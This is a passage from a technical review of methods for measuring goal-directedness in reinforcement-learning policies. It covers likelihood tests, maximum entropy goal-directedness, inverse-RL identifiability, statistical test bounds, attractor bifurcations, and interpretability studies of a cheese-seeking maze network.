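|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
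| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The path between two balloons counts as an agent's only because the calculation allowed for rare changes of goal. With a single fixed goal, the agent score was 92.14 and the calculation favored the device description.

The circling path is an attractor, since it is a cycle that repeats, but a few fixed reactions explain it better than any of the four goals. The calculation also attributed a wall-following path to a device. An observer might say that it "wants to avoid walls", but the calculation did not consider that goal. A verdict of "device" may therefore mean only that the right goal was missing from the list.

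It may also mean that neither description fits well. The random path received a 0.92 probability of coming from a device, but guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have scored 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either description. An investigator should include this guess as a third option.

Langosco and colleagues used the same test to define goal misgeneralization formally. A policy misgeneralizes in new conditions if it earns little reward but the agent description still predicts its paths better, on average, than the device description does. They checked this definition in a 20 × 20 grid, treating every accessible square as a possible goal. After the goal had moved, a policy that took the shortest path to the old location scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, giving a 0.9999 probability that it was an agent. A policy that had memorised one route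 scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, giving a probability of 0.0674.

The experimenters generated these paths with rules that imitate the two kinds of failure, rather than with a network. Their route-memoriser started in a random place and moved at random for 50 steps, but if it crossed its memorised route, it followed that route to the end. Fifty random moves score about 69.3 by simple guessing, which is almost exactly the device score. The test showed that the policy was not heading anywhere, but it did not find a mechanism that explained the behaviour. The same policy would have looked like an agent if every run had begun on its memorised route.

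The test also cannot distinguish a target from a mistake that attracts the agent. On an open grid, any path that only goes up and right is a shortest path to its endpoint. One of Dash's agents that climbs to a false peak in its value estimates may well take such a path, and if every square is a candidate goal, the test will identify the false peak as the agent's goal. That is a fair description of where the agent steers, but longer training might remove the peak.

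The test is hard to scale up. Langosco and colleagues say that sensible prior probabilities for the possible goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that the original experiments used only small grid worlds.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of a choice between two classes. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. The calculation has four steps.

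1. Choose a utility function U that represents the suspected goal.
2. For every level of success at U that a policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. These policies form a family that runs from very bad through pure chance to optimal. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the policy except how well it does.
3. Find the member of the family, q, that best predicts the actions of the real policy π.
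4. Subtract the score of a uniform guess, which gives all n available actions the same probability.

In symbols, with s for what the agent observes and a for what it does at each decision,

MEG(π, U) = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ].

The sum covers all decisions in a run, and E is the average over runs of π.

Suppose a mouse makes a single choice: it sees cheese on the left or the right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. With one decision, the members of the family choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably they pursue the goal. The best match has β = ln 2, which gives the correct move a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. Its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess scores ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19.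 A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and has an MEG of 0.69.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because knowing where the cheese is predicts avoidance as well as it predicts pursuit. The investigator therefore has to check the direction separately. The maximum score also increases by ln n with each decision, where n is the number of possible moves, so a task with ten decisions and four possible moves at each has a maximum of 13.9. She has to adjust for this to compare scores from tasks of different lengths.

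If the policy's actions cannot affect U, every policy does equally well, the family contains only the uniform guess, and MEG is zero. MEG therefore rules out one kind of false goal. For example, if a maze carries every mouse to the same room whatever it does, being in that room has a MEG of zero.

Random errors can sharply lower a policy's MEG. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which the agent has to reach the top right corner without stepping on a row of cliff squares, while gusts of wind push it towards them. An optimal policy for a single goal square had an MEG of 37.8 with respect to its reward, while policies built to make random errors 10% of the time scored 2.4. This is probably because the family in step 2 makes harmful errors less often than harmless ones, whereas these policies made errors regardless of the consequences. With a utility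 function fitted to its behaviour, the same policy scored 26.1. A low score for the intended goal may therefore result from a wrong model of the policy's mistakes.

The fitted score comes from extending the method to unknown goals. Instead of using one given U, an algorithm searches a class of utility functions, here represented by a small neural network, and keeps the best predictor it finds. The search may miss the best function in the class, so its scores are lower bounds. For the optimal policy, it found a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 that the true reward gives.

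### Goals that look too narrow or too near

The search for unknown goals tends to find a narrower goal than the real one. In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in CliffWorld from one square to as many as four and computed an optimal policy for each size.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
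| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal region, more policies do well by chance, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. But an optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, because a longer trip would reduce its reward. Its behaviour therefore also fits a narrower goal that includes only those squares. Fewer policies would do well at the narrower goal, so that goal receives the higher score.

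An investigator using attractor analysis can make the same mistake. Suppose someone is happy with any seat in a cinema but always enters by the left-hand door, and so always sits on the left. The investigator would find a small, stable end state and conclude that the person wants those particular seats. To find the wider goal, the investigator could have the person enter by different doors, or fill the nearest seats and see whether the person readily takes the next ones. CliffWorld's agent always starts in the same corner, so its usual runs cannot show whether its goal is wider than the end state it reaches.

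We can also mistake a step toward a goal for the goal itself. Suppose a mouse can leave a room by either of two doors, and a slide behind each door carries it the rest of the way. The left slide leads to cheese 90% of the time, and the right slide 20%. If the mouse always takes the left door, it may be after the cheese, or it may simply prefer that door.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure can never favour the cheese here. Let D be the mouse's decisions, T the final outcome, and S an intermediate state that screens off T from D, which means that once S is known, the decisions carry no further information about T. Then

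MEG(D, T) ≤ MEG(D, S),

where each side allows any utility function over the outcomes named. The proof takes a utility function for T and constructs an equivalent one for S by giving each intermediate state its average final utility:

U_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) U_T(t), summed over the final outcomes t.

If cheese is worth 1, the left-hand door is worth 0.9 and the right-hand door 0.2. Every policy has the same expected utility whether we assign utility to the cheese or to the doors, so a suitable preference between doors predicts everything that a desire for cheese predicts.

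The paper concludes that an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so an investigator need not follow every run into the distant future. But an end state she finds earlier may be only a means. To find out, she has to change what that state leads to, for example by making the right-hand slide the one that usually leads to cheese. If the mouse can see the change and switches doors, it was pursuing the cheese. If it keeps to the left, it may prefer that door, or it may never have learned how the slides work.

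MacDermott and colleagues mention two further limits. A score depends on which variables the analyst measures, and with a flexible enough utility function, every deterministic policy is perfectly directed towards its own actions. The score also depends on where the policy spends its time, so two policies that differ only in their first move may visit different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to later work.

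### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They support this partly with examples that are awkward for MEG. In one, the mouse's grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and a random walk is indistinguishable from a search for cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MEG is zero in both, but they point out that zero is also the highest possible score in these cases, so all behaviours are rated equally goal-directed.

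These examples are weak objections to attractor analysis. A mouse that cannot affect the outcome gives no evidence about whether it wants that outcome, so a score of zero is reasonable as long as no one takes it as proof that the mouse has no goal.

Their argument from granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece, cheese now or cheese at some point, or just an end to its hunger. Adding a statement to a set that describes one goal gives a description of a slightly different goal, and there is no general way to tell which of the two a system has. Other agents make it even harder to tell. When two mice compete for the same cheese, a mouse that walks away from it may have lost the scent or may be bluffing, and the number of strategies to consider grows exponentially.

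Looking inside the network may not show whether a stable end state is a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from the raw parameters which task each network had learned. The further classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that a known difference in task can be hard to recover from parameters, but it is weak evidence about reinforcement-learning policies because the networks were simple linear classifiers trained on artificial data.

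Measures of agency can also depend on how the analyst draws the model. Kenton and colleagues' method requires the analyst to distinguish ordinary variables from "mechanism" variables, which represent the rules governing the ordinary ones. MacDermott and colleagues show that the method finds an agent in their mouse example only if the model includes mechanism variables.

Those who follow Dennett accept much of this. On the instrumentalist view, a system's goal is whatever goal best predicts its behaviour, and there is no further fact about the goal to measure. Orseau and colleagues say that whether to treat a system as an agent or a device depends on what the observer knows and how well they can use each kind of explanation. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. *Formalising the intentional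 stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle.

Rajcic and Søgaard reply that an instrumentalist who claims to measure goals brings back the hidden inner property that instrumentalism was meant to do without. They say the number describes the fit between a system and the model used to observe it. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. But they accept that goal measures can have practical value if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

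For attractor analysis, the disagreement affects the wording of a result more than the experiments. An investigator can observe where the mouse finishes after she moves the cheese, whatever her theory of goals. But the claim "the mouse wants the corner" depends on which goals she considered, which baseline she used and which mazes she built, so she should report these with the result. If the corner was the brightest square in every maze, the claim "the mouse wants the brightest square" fits every run so far equally well. To distinguish the two claims, she would have to move the light away from the corner.

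## How much a finite set of tests can rule out

Suppose an investigator has moved the cheese, the walls and the starting square many times, and one description of the mouse's goal has fitted every result. She could still be wrong, because the description may fail in a small share of mazes she didn't sample, or a rival description may fit the same results.

### A run of tests without exceptions

Let p be the share of mazes in which the description fails. If the investigator draws N mazes independently at random, her chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, because any higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives

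N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/N. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases. With 10 tests, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall of CoinRun passable, the agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The upper bound on the rate of exceptions is therefore 3/114, or about 2.6%. This bound applies only to episodes in which the agent reached the wall. Lowering it to 1% would have required about 300 such episodes without an exception, and lowering it to 0.1% about 3,000. With one exception in N episodes, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, which is 1.6% for 300 episodes.

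The tests have to be independent. An investigator who starts the mouse from 100 squares in each of 10 mazes has 1,000 runs, but only 10 independent tests of the mouse's target if that target depends on the maze. Her bound on the share of mazes with a different target is then 26%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent tests would give. Repeating a deterministic run from the same state adds no evidence.

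The bound also applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution as her tests. Suppose the basin of a spurious attractor contains one in 10,000 starting states. A sample of 114 random starts will miss it about 99% of the time, and the bound of 2.6% will still be correct. But an adversary who finds the basin can make the description fail every time by starting the agent there.

The bound also gives no reason to prefer one description over another that fits equally well. For example, "moves right" and "moves away from its starting point" both fit all 114 episodes. Another 10,000 episodes with the agent starting on the left could lower the bound to 0.03% for both.

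### What one environment leaves open

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have worked out how far an experimenter can narrow down an agent's possible goals by choosing its environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an agent that moves among d states and acts optimally for an unknown reward R, which assigns a number to each state. In each experiment, the experimenter chooses an environment and sees which action the agent would take there in every state.

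They start from an earlier theorem by Ng and Russell. A policy π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π is the same table for the actions the policy chooses. I is the identity matrix, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is between 0 and 1. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of every state to an agent that follows π. The inequality therefore requires that the next state after the policy's own action be, on average, at least as valuable as the next state after any other action.

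The experimenter knows everything in this formula except R, so each inequality is a linear constraint on R. A maze with 100 squares and five actions yields 400 constraints. Usually, many rewards satisfy all the constraints but would lead the agent to behave differently elsewhere. In one example from Amin and Singh, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little but have no reason to stop there while x is near.

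Each added environment brings its own constraints, and only rewards that satisfy all of them remain possible. Suppose new walls in a second environment put x eleven steps away and y four steps away, and the agent now goes to y and stays. If γ is 0.8 and no other square gives any reward, then 0.8⁴R(y) ≥ 0.8¹¹R(x), so y must be worth at least 0.21 times as much as x. If the agent goes to x in a third environment, where x is ten steps away and y is still four, then y is worth at most 0.26 times as much as x.

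No experiment can remove all ambiguity about the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, never changes what an optimal agent does, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) produce identical behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and treat it as harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. They use the term experimental unidentifiability for rewards that fit the results so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

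Tests also can't rule out a constant reward, because an agent that values all states equally may do anything, including what the experimenter observed. This is more of a problem, since a constant reward would mean that the agent has no goal. An investigator can address it by comparing the policy with a baseline. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does something similar by choosing, from the rewards not ruled out, one that most clearly separates the observed agents from a policy known to be much worse.

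### How many environments an experimenter needs

Amin and Singh first suppose that the experimenter can choose any dynamics, so that an action can take the agent from any state to any other. She can then use a three-stage method to find R to within ε, apart from scale and shift, and the number of environments she needs grows only as log(d/ε).

1. Find the best state with a knockout tournament. Put the states in pairs, and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other member of the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it values more. One environment can hold d/2 pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates.
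2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α by repeated halving until the agent is nearly indifferent. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, the state is then worth 1 − α. All the states can go through this search at once.

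For 1,024 states and an error of at most 0.01, this takes 10 environments for the best state, 10 for the worst and 7 for the gambles, or 27 in total. The experimenter must see the agent's choice in all 1,024 states of each environment, which makes more than 27,000 observations. In a simulator, she can collect these by querying the frozen policy once per state in each environment.

Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who must choose from a fixed menu of environments. She measures progress by the volume of possible rewards that her experiments have excluded. At each step, the greedy rule picks the environment that is sure to exclude the most, even if the agent's behaviour there turns out to be the least informative possible. Let OPT_n be the largest volume that any strategy can guarantee to exclude with n environments. The greedy rule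 excludes at least OPT_n − ε if it uses

B = n ln(OPT_n / ε)

environments. The proof relies on diminishing returns, since an environment never excludes more when it comes later in the sequence. From this it follows that each greedy step closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap to OPT_n. After B steps the gap is at most OPT_n(1 − 1/n)^B, which is no more than OPT_n e^(−B/n), and setting this equal to ε gives the formula. If the best strategy could exclude nearly everything with 5 environments, the greedy rule would need about 23 to come within 1% of it.

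They tested the greedy rule on simulated 10 × 10 mazes, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for some square. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 with greedy selection and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. An error of 0.97 is enough to miss one of the minor rewards entirely. The random methods had nearly stopped improving by then, perhaps because the mazes they usually produced could add little new information.

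### Later work on choosing environments

Far fewer environments may be enough if the agent is noisy in a known way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that choose better actions more often. How often such an agent takes each action shows how strongly it prefers one to another, while an optimal agent's choices show only which it prefers. They showed that observing such a noisy agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to an added constant.

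Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that an experimenter can check to tell whether two environments are "sufficiently different". One environment with S states leaves S unknowns, the values of its states. Two environments leave 2S unknowns, linked by a system of linear equations. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when that system's matrix has rank 2S − 1.

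They also found a case in which no number of environments is enough. If the agent cannot affect some part of the state, such as the weather, it may value sunshine without its behavior ever showing it. This uncertainty does not matter for predicting where the agent will go.

These results let the reward depend on the agent's state and action but not on the state that follows. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that restriction and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about learning from one environment. If the dynamics then change in even one state, a reward that fits all the original behaviour can be as wrong as their measure allows. For example, if a door always leads to a corridor, the agent's behaviour doesn't show how much it would value finding a garden there instead. This is a worst-case result, so it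 doesn't show that such extreme errors are common. But it does mean that a new environment's similarity to the tested one doesn't by itself guarantee that the inferred reward will be accurate there.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose each new environment by picking the one in which they expect their current estimate of the reward to do worst. In one test, a simulated expert walked to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze it always visited the same goal, so the other two stayed hidden. Three randomly generated mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, but three mazes chosen by their method, with two runs in each, revealed every goal and nearly all the lava.

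Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose from a menu of environments the one that can still reveal the most about the reward. They assume a noisily optimal agent and a reward built from known features. After an initial phase of trying every environment in turn, the error across the menu shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the menu's size. With a menu of 100 mazes, a version without the initial phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as trying the mazes in turn did after 100. For an environment outside the menu, part of the error may never shrink, because it concerns features of the reward that no environment on the menu can reveal.

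Kleine Buening and colleagues treat unsolvable mazes as wasted tests, but the method of Villin and colleagues often selected them. When walls block every goal, their simulated agent wanders evenly, which shows that it values all reachable squares equally. A trained network might behave oddly in such a maze simply because it was never trained on one, so an unsolvable maze is probably a poor test of a real policy.

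### Optimal behaviour and a single reward

All these results depend on how well the agent acts. Under Amin and Singh's strict assumption of optimality, one mistake can remove the true reward from the set, and later experiments cannot restore it. If the mouse gets stuck in a dead end, an experimenter using this method has to infer that it likes dead ends. Optimal behaviour also requires the agent to know how each new environment works, and a frozen network without memory cannot adapt to a rule change that does not appear in its input.

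*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that if we assume nothing about an agent's competence, any reward can explain any behaviour, given a suitable kind of incompetence. A mouse that always runs to the corner may want to be there and be good at getting there, or it may want to avoid the corner and be perfectly bad at avoiding it. Watching the mouse in more mazes does not help. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Attractor analysis avoids this problem because a policy's effective goal depends only on its behaviour, but it still has to tell targets from traps.

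The results also assume that one reward governs the agent in every environment, which is what allows a result in one maze to exclude a goal in all the others. Suppose the mouse heads for one of ten features, such as the cheese, the brightest square or a blue tile. The investigator builds a maze with two arms and distributes the features between them in four different ways:

| Test | Features in the left arm | Features in the right arm |
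|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 10 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 | 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |

Each feature has its own sequence of arms, so a mouse that goes right, left, left, right must be heading for feature 6. Three tests would not be enough to distinguish ten features, because they have only eight possible results. Four tests have sixteen, six of which match no feature. If a mouse produces one of those six, for example by always turning left, the investigator knows that her list is incomplete.

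If the mouse's target instead depends freely on which of ten features are present, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts, and the target in one can't be inferred from the targets in others. Even with only two possible targets, the investigator has to test every context, because after 1,023 tests the target in the last context could still be either one. She could try to use a single reward function again by counting the ten features as part of the state, but a maze of 100 squares would then have 102,400 states. Amin and Singh's method would need only about 41 environments instead of 21, but she would have to observe the mouse's choice in all 102,400 states of each.

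The task is much easier if there is a limit on how the features interact. If one feature, or a combination of two, is enough to change the target whatever the others are, six contexts can reveal that the target changes, because they can include every pair of the ten features in all four combinations of present and absent. Even without such a limit, the investigator can sample contexts at random. If she draws 300 and finds the same target in each, she can estimate that at most about 1% of contexts, or roughly 10 of the 1,024, are exceptions, though she won't know which ones.

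### When to stop and what to report

The investigator can reasonably stop choosing new environments once the surviving descriptions predict the same end state in every environment she can build. Until then, she can follow the greedy rule of picking the environment whose least helpful result would leave the fewest survivors. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards. If the expected loss from uncertainty about the reward is zero even in the worst available environment, then the average of the remaining rewards, weighted by their probability, leads to optimal behaviour in every available environment. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that as long as the learned policy has a real chance of being wrong, there is some state in which watching the expert should still be informative. Neither result covers unavailable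 environments.

Random tests need a different stopping rule. The investigator should decide what exception rate she can accept, calculate N from it, and run exactly that many tests. If she instead keeps testing until she gets 100 successes in a row, the 3/N bound no longer holds.

She should also keep some tests out of the search for a description. Suppose she compares k descriptions on the same N random tests and keeps one that fits them all. The chance that at least one description with a failure rate above p survives is at most k(1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives a bound of about

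ln(k / 0.05) / N.

If a description of the policy's goal correctly predicts the end state in all N tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/N. If the researcher chose it from 20 descriptions using 100 tests, the bound is 6%, and even this is too low if she invented some of the descriptions after seeing the results. She can fix this by settling on one description, drawing new environments at random, and writing down the predicted end state for each before running the policy. The 3/N bound applies to these new tests, but not to environments she picked because they separate rival goals, since those are not a random sample.

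The report should include the descriptions of the goal that the tests did not rule out and how much the differences between them matter. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show how to calculate this for rewards. They find the largest loss each possible decision could have under any reward that fits the data, then choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. If that loss is still too large, the data are not good enough for the intended use. By the same reasoning, two remaining descriptions of a goal may be interchangeable for someone who will use the policy only where both predict the same end state.

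For the CoinRun agent, such a report would give the 2.6% bound and state that it holds only for levels from the same generator. It would list "heads for the wall" as ruled out and "moves away from its starting point" as not ruled out. Anyone planning to start the agent on the right would then know that the bound does not apply.

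## Policies whose target changes with context or outside the tested conditions

Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese when the cheese is at most five squares away, and otherwise heads for the upper right corner. An investigator who always places the cheese one to five squares away will see the mouse reach it every time. After 10,000 such tests, the upper bound on the rate of exceptions is 0.03%, which is correct for cheese at those distances. But no number of these tests would show that the mouse heads for the corner when the cheese is six squares away.

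### How a small change can remove an end state

Applying the same rule in a corridor shows what happens to the attractors near such a switch. The corridor has 20 cells, and cell 20, at the right-hand end, replaces the corner. A trial ends when the mouse reaches the cheese.

| Position of the cheese | Starting cells that lead to the cheese | Starting cells that lead to cell 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 8 | 1 to 13 | 14 to 20 |
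| Cell 12 | 1 to 17 | 18 to 20 |
| Cell 14 | 1 to 19 | 20 |
| Cell 15 | 1 to 20 | None |

As the cheese moves right, its basin takes over more of the corridor. When it reaches cell 15, the attractor at cell 20 disappears, because even a mouse at the far end is within five cells of the cheese. Moving the cheese by one cell can also move an end state much further. A mouse that starts in cell 14 finishes in cell 20 if the cheese is in cell 8, but in cell 9 if the cheese is there. An investigator who always started the mouse in cell 1 would miss these changes, because the mouse would always come within five cells of the cheese on its way right and go to it.

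This mouse has a threshold built into its rule, but a policy whose values change smoothly can switch just as suddenly. In the corridor of six cells, the agent in cell 5 went to cell 6 and back because the network assigned cell 6 a value of 0.5 and cell 4 only 0.3. Suppose a gradual change in the lighting raises the value of cell 4. The end states stay the same until that value passes 0.5. The agent in cell 5 then moves to cell 4 instead of cell 6, so the loop breaks and every cell leads to cell 3. Mathematicians use the term bifurcation for a point where a gradual change alters the number or kind of attractors.

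Datseris, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Global continuation as a complement to traditional continuation and bifurcation analysis*, describe a way to follow all the attractors of a system while its conditions change:

1. Run the system from many sampled starting states and record its attractors and the share of starts that each one captures.
2. Change the conditions slightly and run it again, starting from points on the old attractors as well as from a new random sample.
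3. Match each attractor to the most similar old one, or give it a new label if none is similar enough.
4. Repeat until the whole range of conditions is covered.

Starting runs from the old attractors helps because random starts can easily miss a small basin. Datseris, Rossi and Wagemakers (2023) note in *Framework for global stability analysis of dynamical systems* that these runs also tend to settle fastest, because an attractor usually moves only slightly when the conditions change slightly.

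In step 3, the analyst decides what counts as the same attractor, usually by measuring the distance between the centres of the old and new attractors. If the maze grows, a mouse that heads for the upper right corner will finish many squares from where it used to. An analyst matching by distance would conclude that the old attractor had vanished and another had appeared, but would find no change if matching by the description "upper right corner". Choosing a matching rule therefore also means choosing between rival descriptions of the goal.

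In the 2026 paper, Datseris and colleagues applied the procedure to recurrent networks that had to remember the latest non-zero value of each of two inputs, which makes four possible memories. The networks made the fewest errors at settings where they had exactly four attractors, all of them resting points with basins of similar size. At other settings they had surplus attractors, or attractors that a very small input could dislodge. The experimenters retrained the network for each setting, so the results don't show how a single network's attractors change with conditions.

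### A maze network with more than one target

The closest real case to the two-rule mouse comes from Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese placed at random within the 5 × 5 region at the upper right corner of each maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes a 64 × 64 pixel image of the maze as input.

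Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 new mazes, with the cheese placed anywhere. The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner begin together and then split at a square the paper calls a decision square. Mini and colleagues discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in its training region, which left 5,239. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

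They then tried to predict from the layout whether it would reach the cheese. They used logistic regression, which adds up the features of a maze with a weight for each and converts the sum into a probability. Of eleven candidate features, three had a stable influence:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the upper right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
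- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

All three distances had negative weights, so the network was less likely to reach cheese that was further away. Together they predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so using the distances removes about 38% of that guess's errors. This shows that the network's choice depends on the maze.

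The third feature, straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, is the most surprising, because the mouse cannot walk through walls and an efficient agent would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two features. The two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.89), and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7%. They also fitted the same model to 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, using about 550 mazes for each. The distance from cheese to corner and the number of steps had negative weights in all 13, but the straight-line distance had a weight of zero in three and a positive weight in one.

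The regression also predicts only whether the network reaches the cheese. In some mazes the network reached neither the cheese nor the corner, and in one it settled towards the bottom right. The regression counts these outcomes as "not cheese", the same as reaching the corner, so its accuracy does not show that the corner is the only other target. Recording the final square of every run, as attractor analysis requires, would have distinguished mazes where the network went to the corner from those where it got stuck or headed elsewhere.

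### What the network's internals added

Mini and colleagues next looked inside the network for activations (the numbers it computes from a picture) that tracked the cheese's position. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16, called channels. The researchers compared the channels for the same maze with the cheese in different places and found 11 whose high values moved with the cheese.

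To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the network's preferred action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places and 11% when it was in the same place.

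A broader check, over all the open squares of 30 mazes, gave a weaker result. The replacement changed the network's action probabilities by 1.26% on average when the other maze had its cheese in a random place, and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The position of the cheese does matter, but most of the change occurred even when the position was the same, so the original 11 channels probably carry other information too.

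When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one channel to a high value, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they removed the cheese, chose a target square and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the path to it. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 for edits to the one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11 channels. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 2.6% of the time.

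Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the search did not find. Edits worked less well for squares far from the path between the start and the upper right corner.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's activations differed with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted that difference while the network ran. The mouse then usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden, but adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. With a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

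The behavioural map could not isolate the effect of the cheese's position, because in the regression that position is correlated with other features of the maze. These experiments change the network's record of the position without changing the maze. When the edited channels indicated cheese far from its training region, the mouse tended to ignore it, just as it ignores real cheese there, so the network probably weighs the cheese against the corner at a stage after these channels.

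But the experiments did not locate that later stage, find what represents the corner, or reveal any new condition under which the target switches. The three distances are still more useful for predicting what the mouse will do in a new maze.

### Looking for targets in other trained policies

Later work has found that networks differ in how they represent a target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent in a maze game called Heist. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. The same channels in the agent's network responded to all of these objects, and the level of activation indicated which one came next.

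In a maze without locks, where the agent could have gone straight to the gem, it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first in 94% of trials. The likely explanation is that activations in this layer rise as the agent collects objects, so adding to them mimics a later stage of the game. But an offset this large pushes the network outside its normal range, and the network may not switch targets in the same way without it. The thesis covers one small network, mostly at a single point in training.

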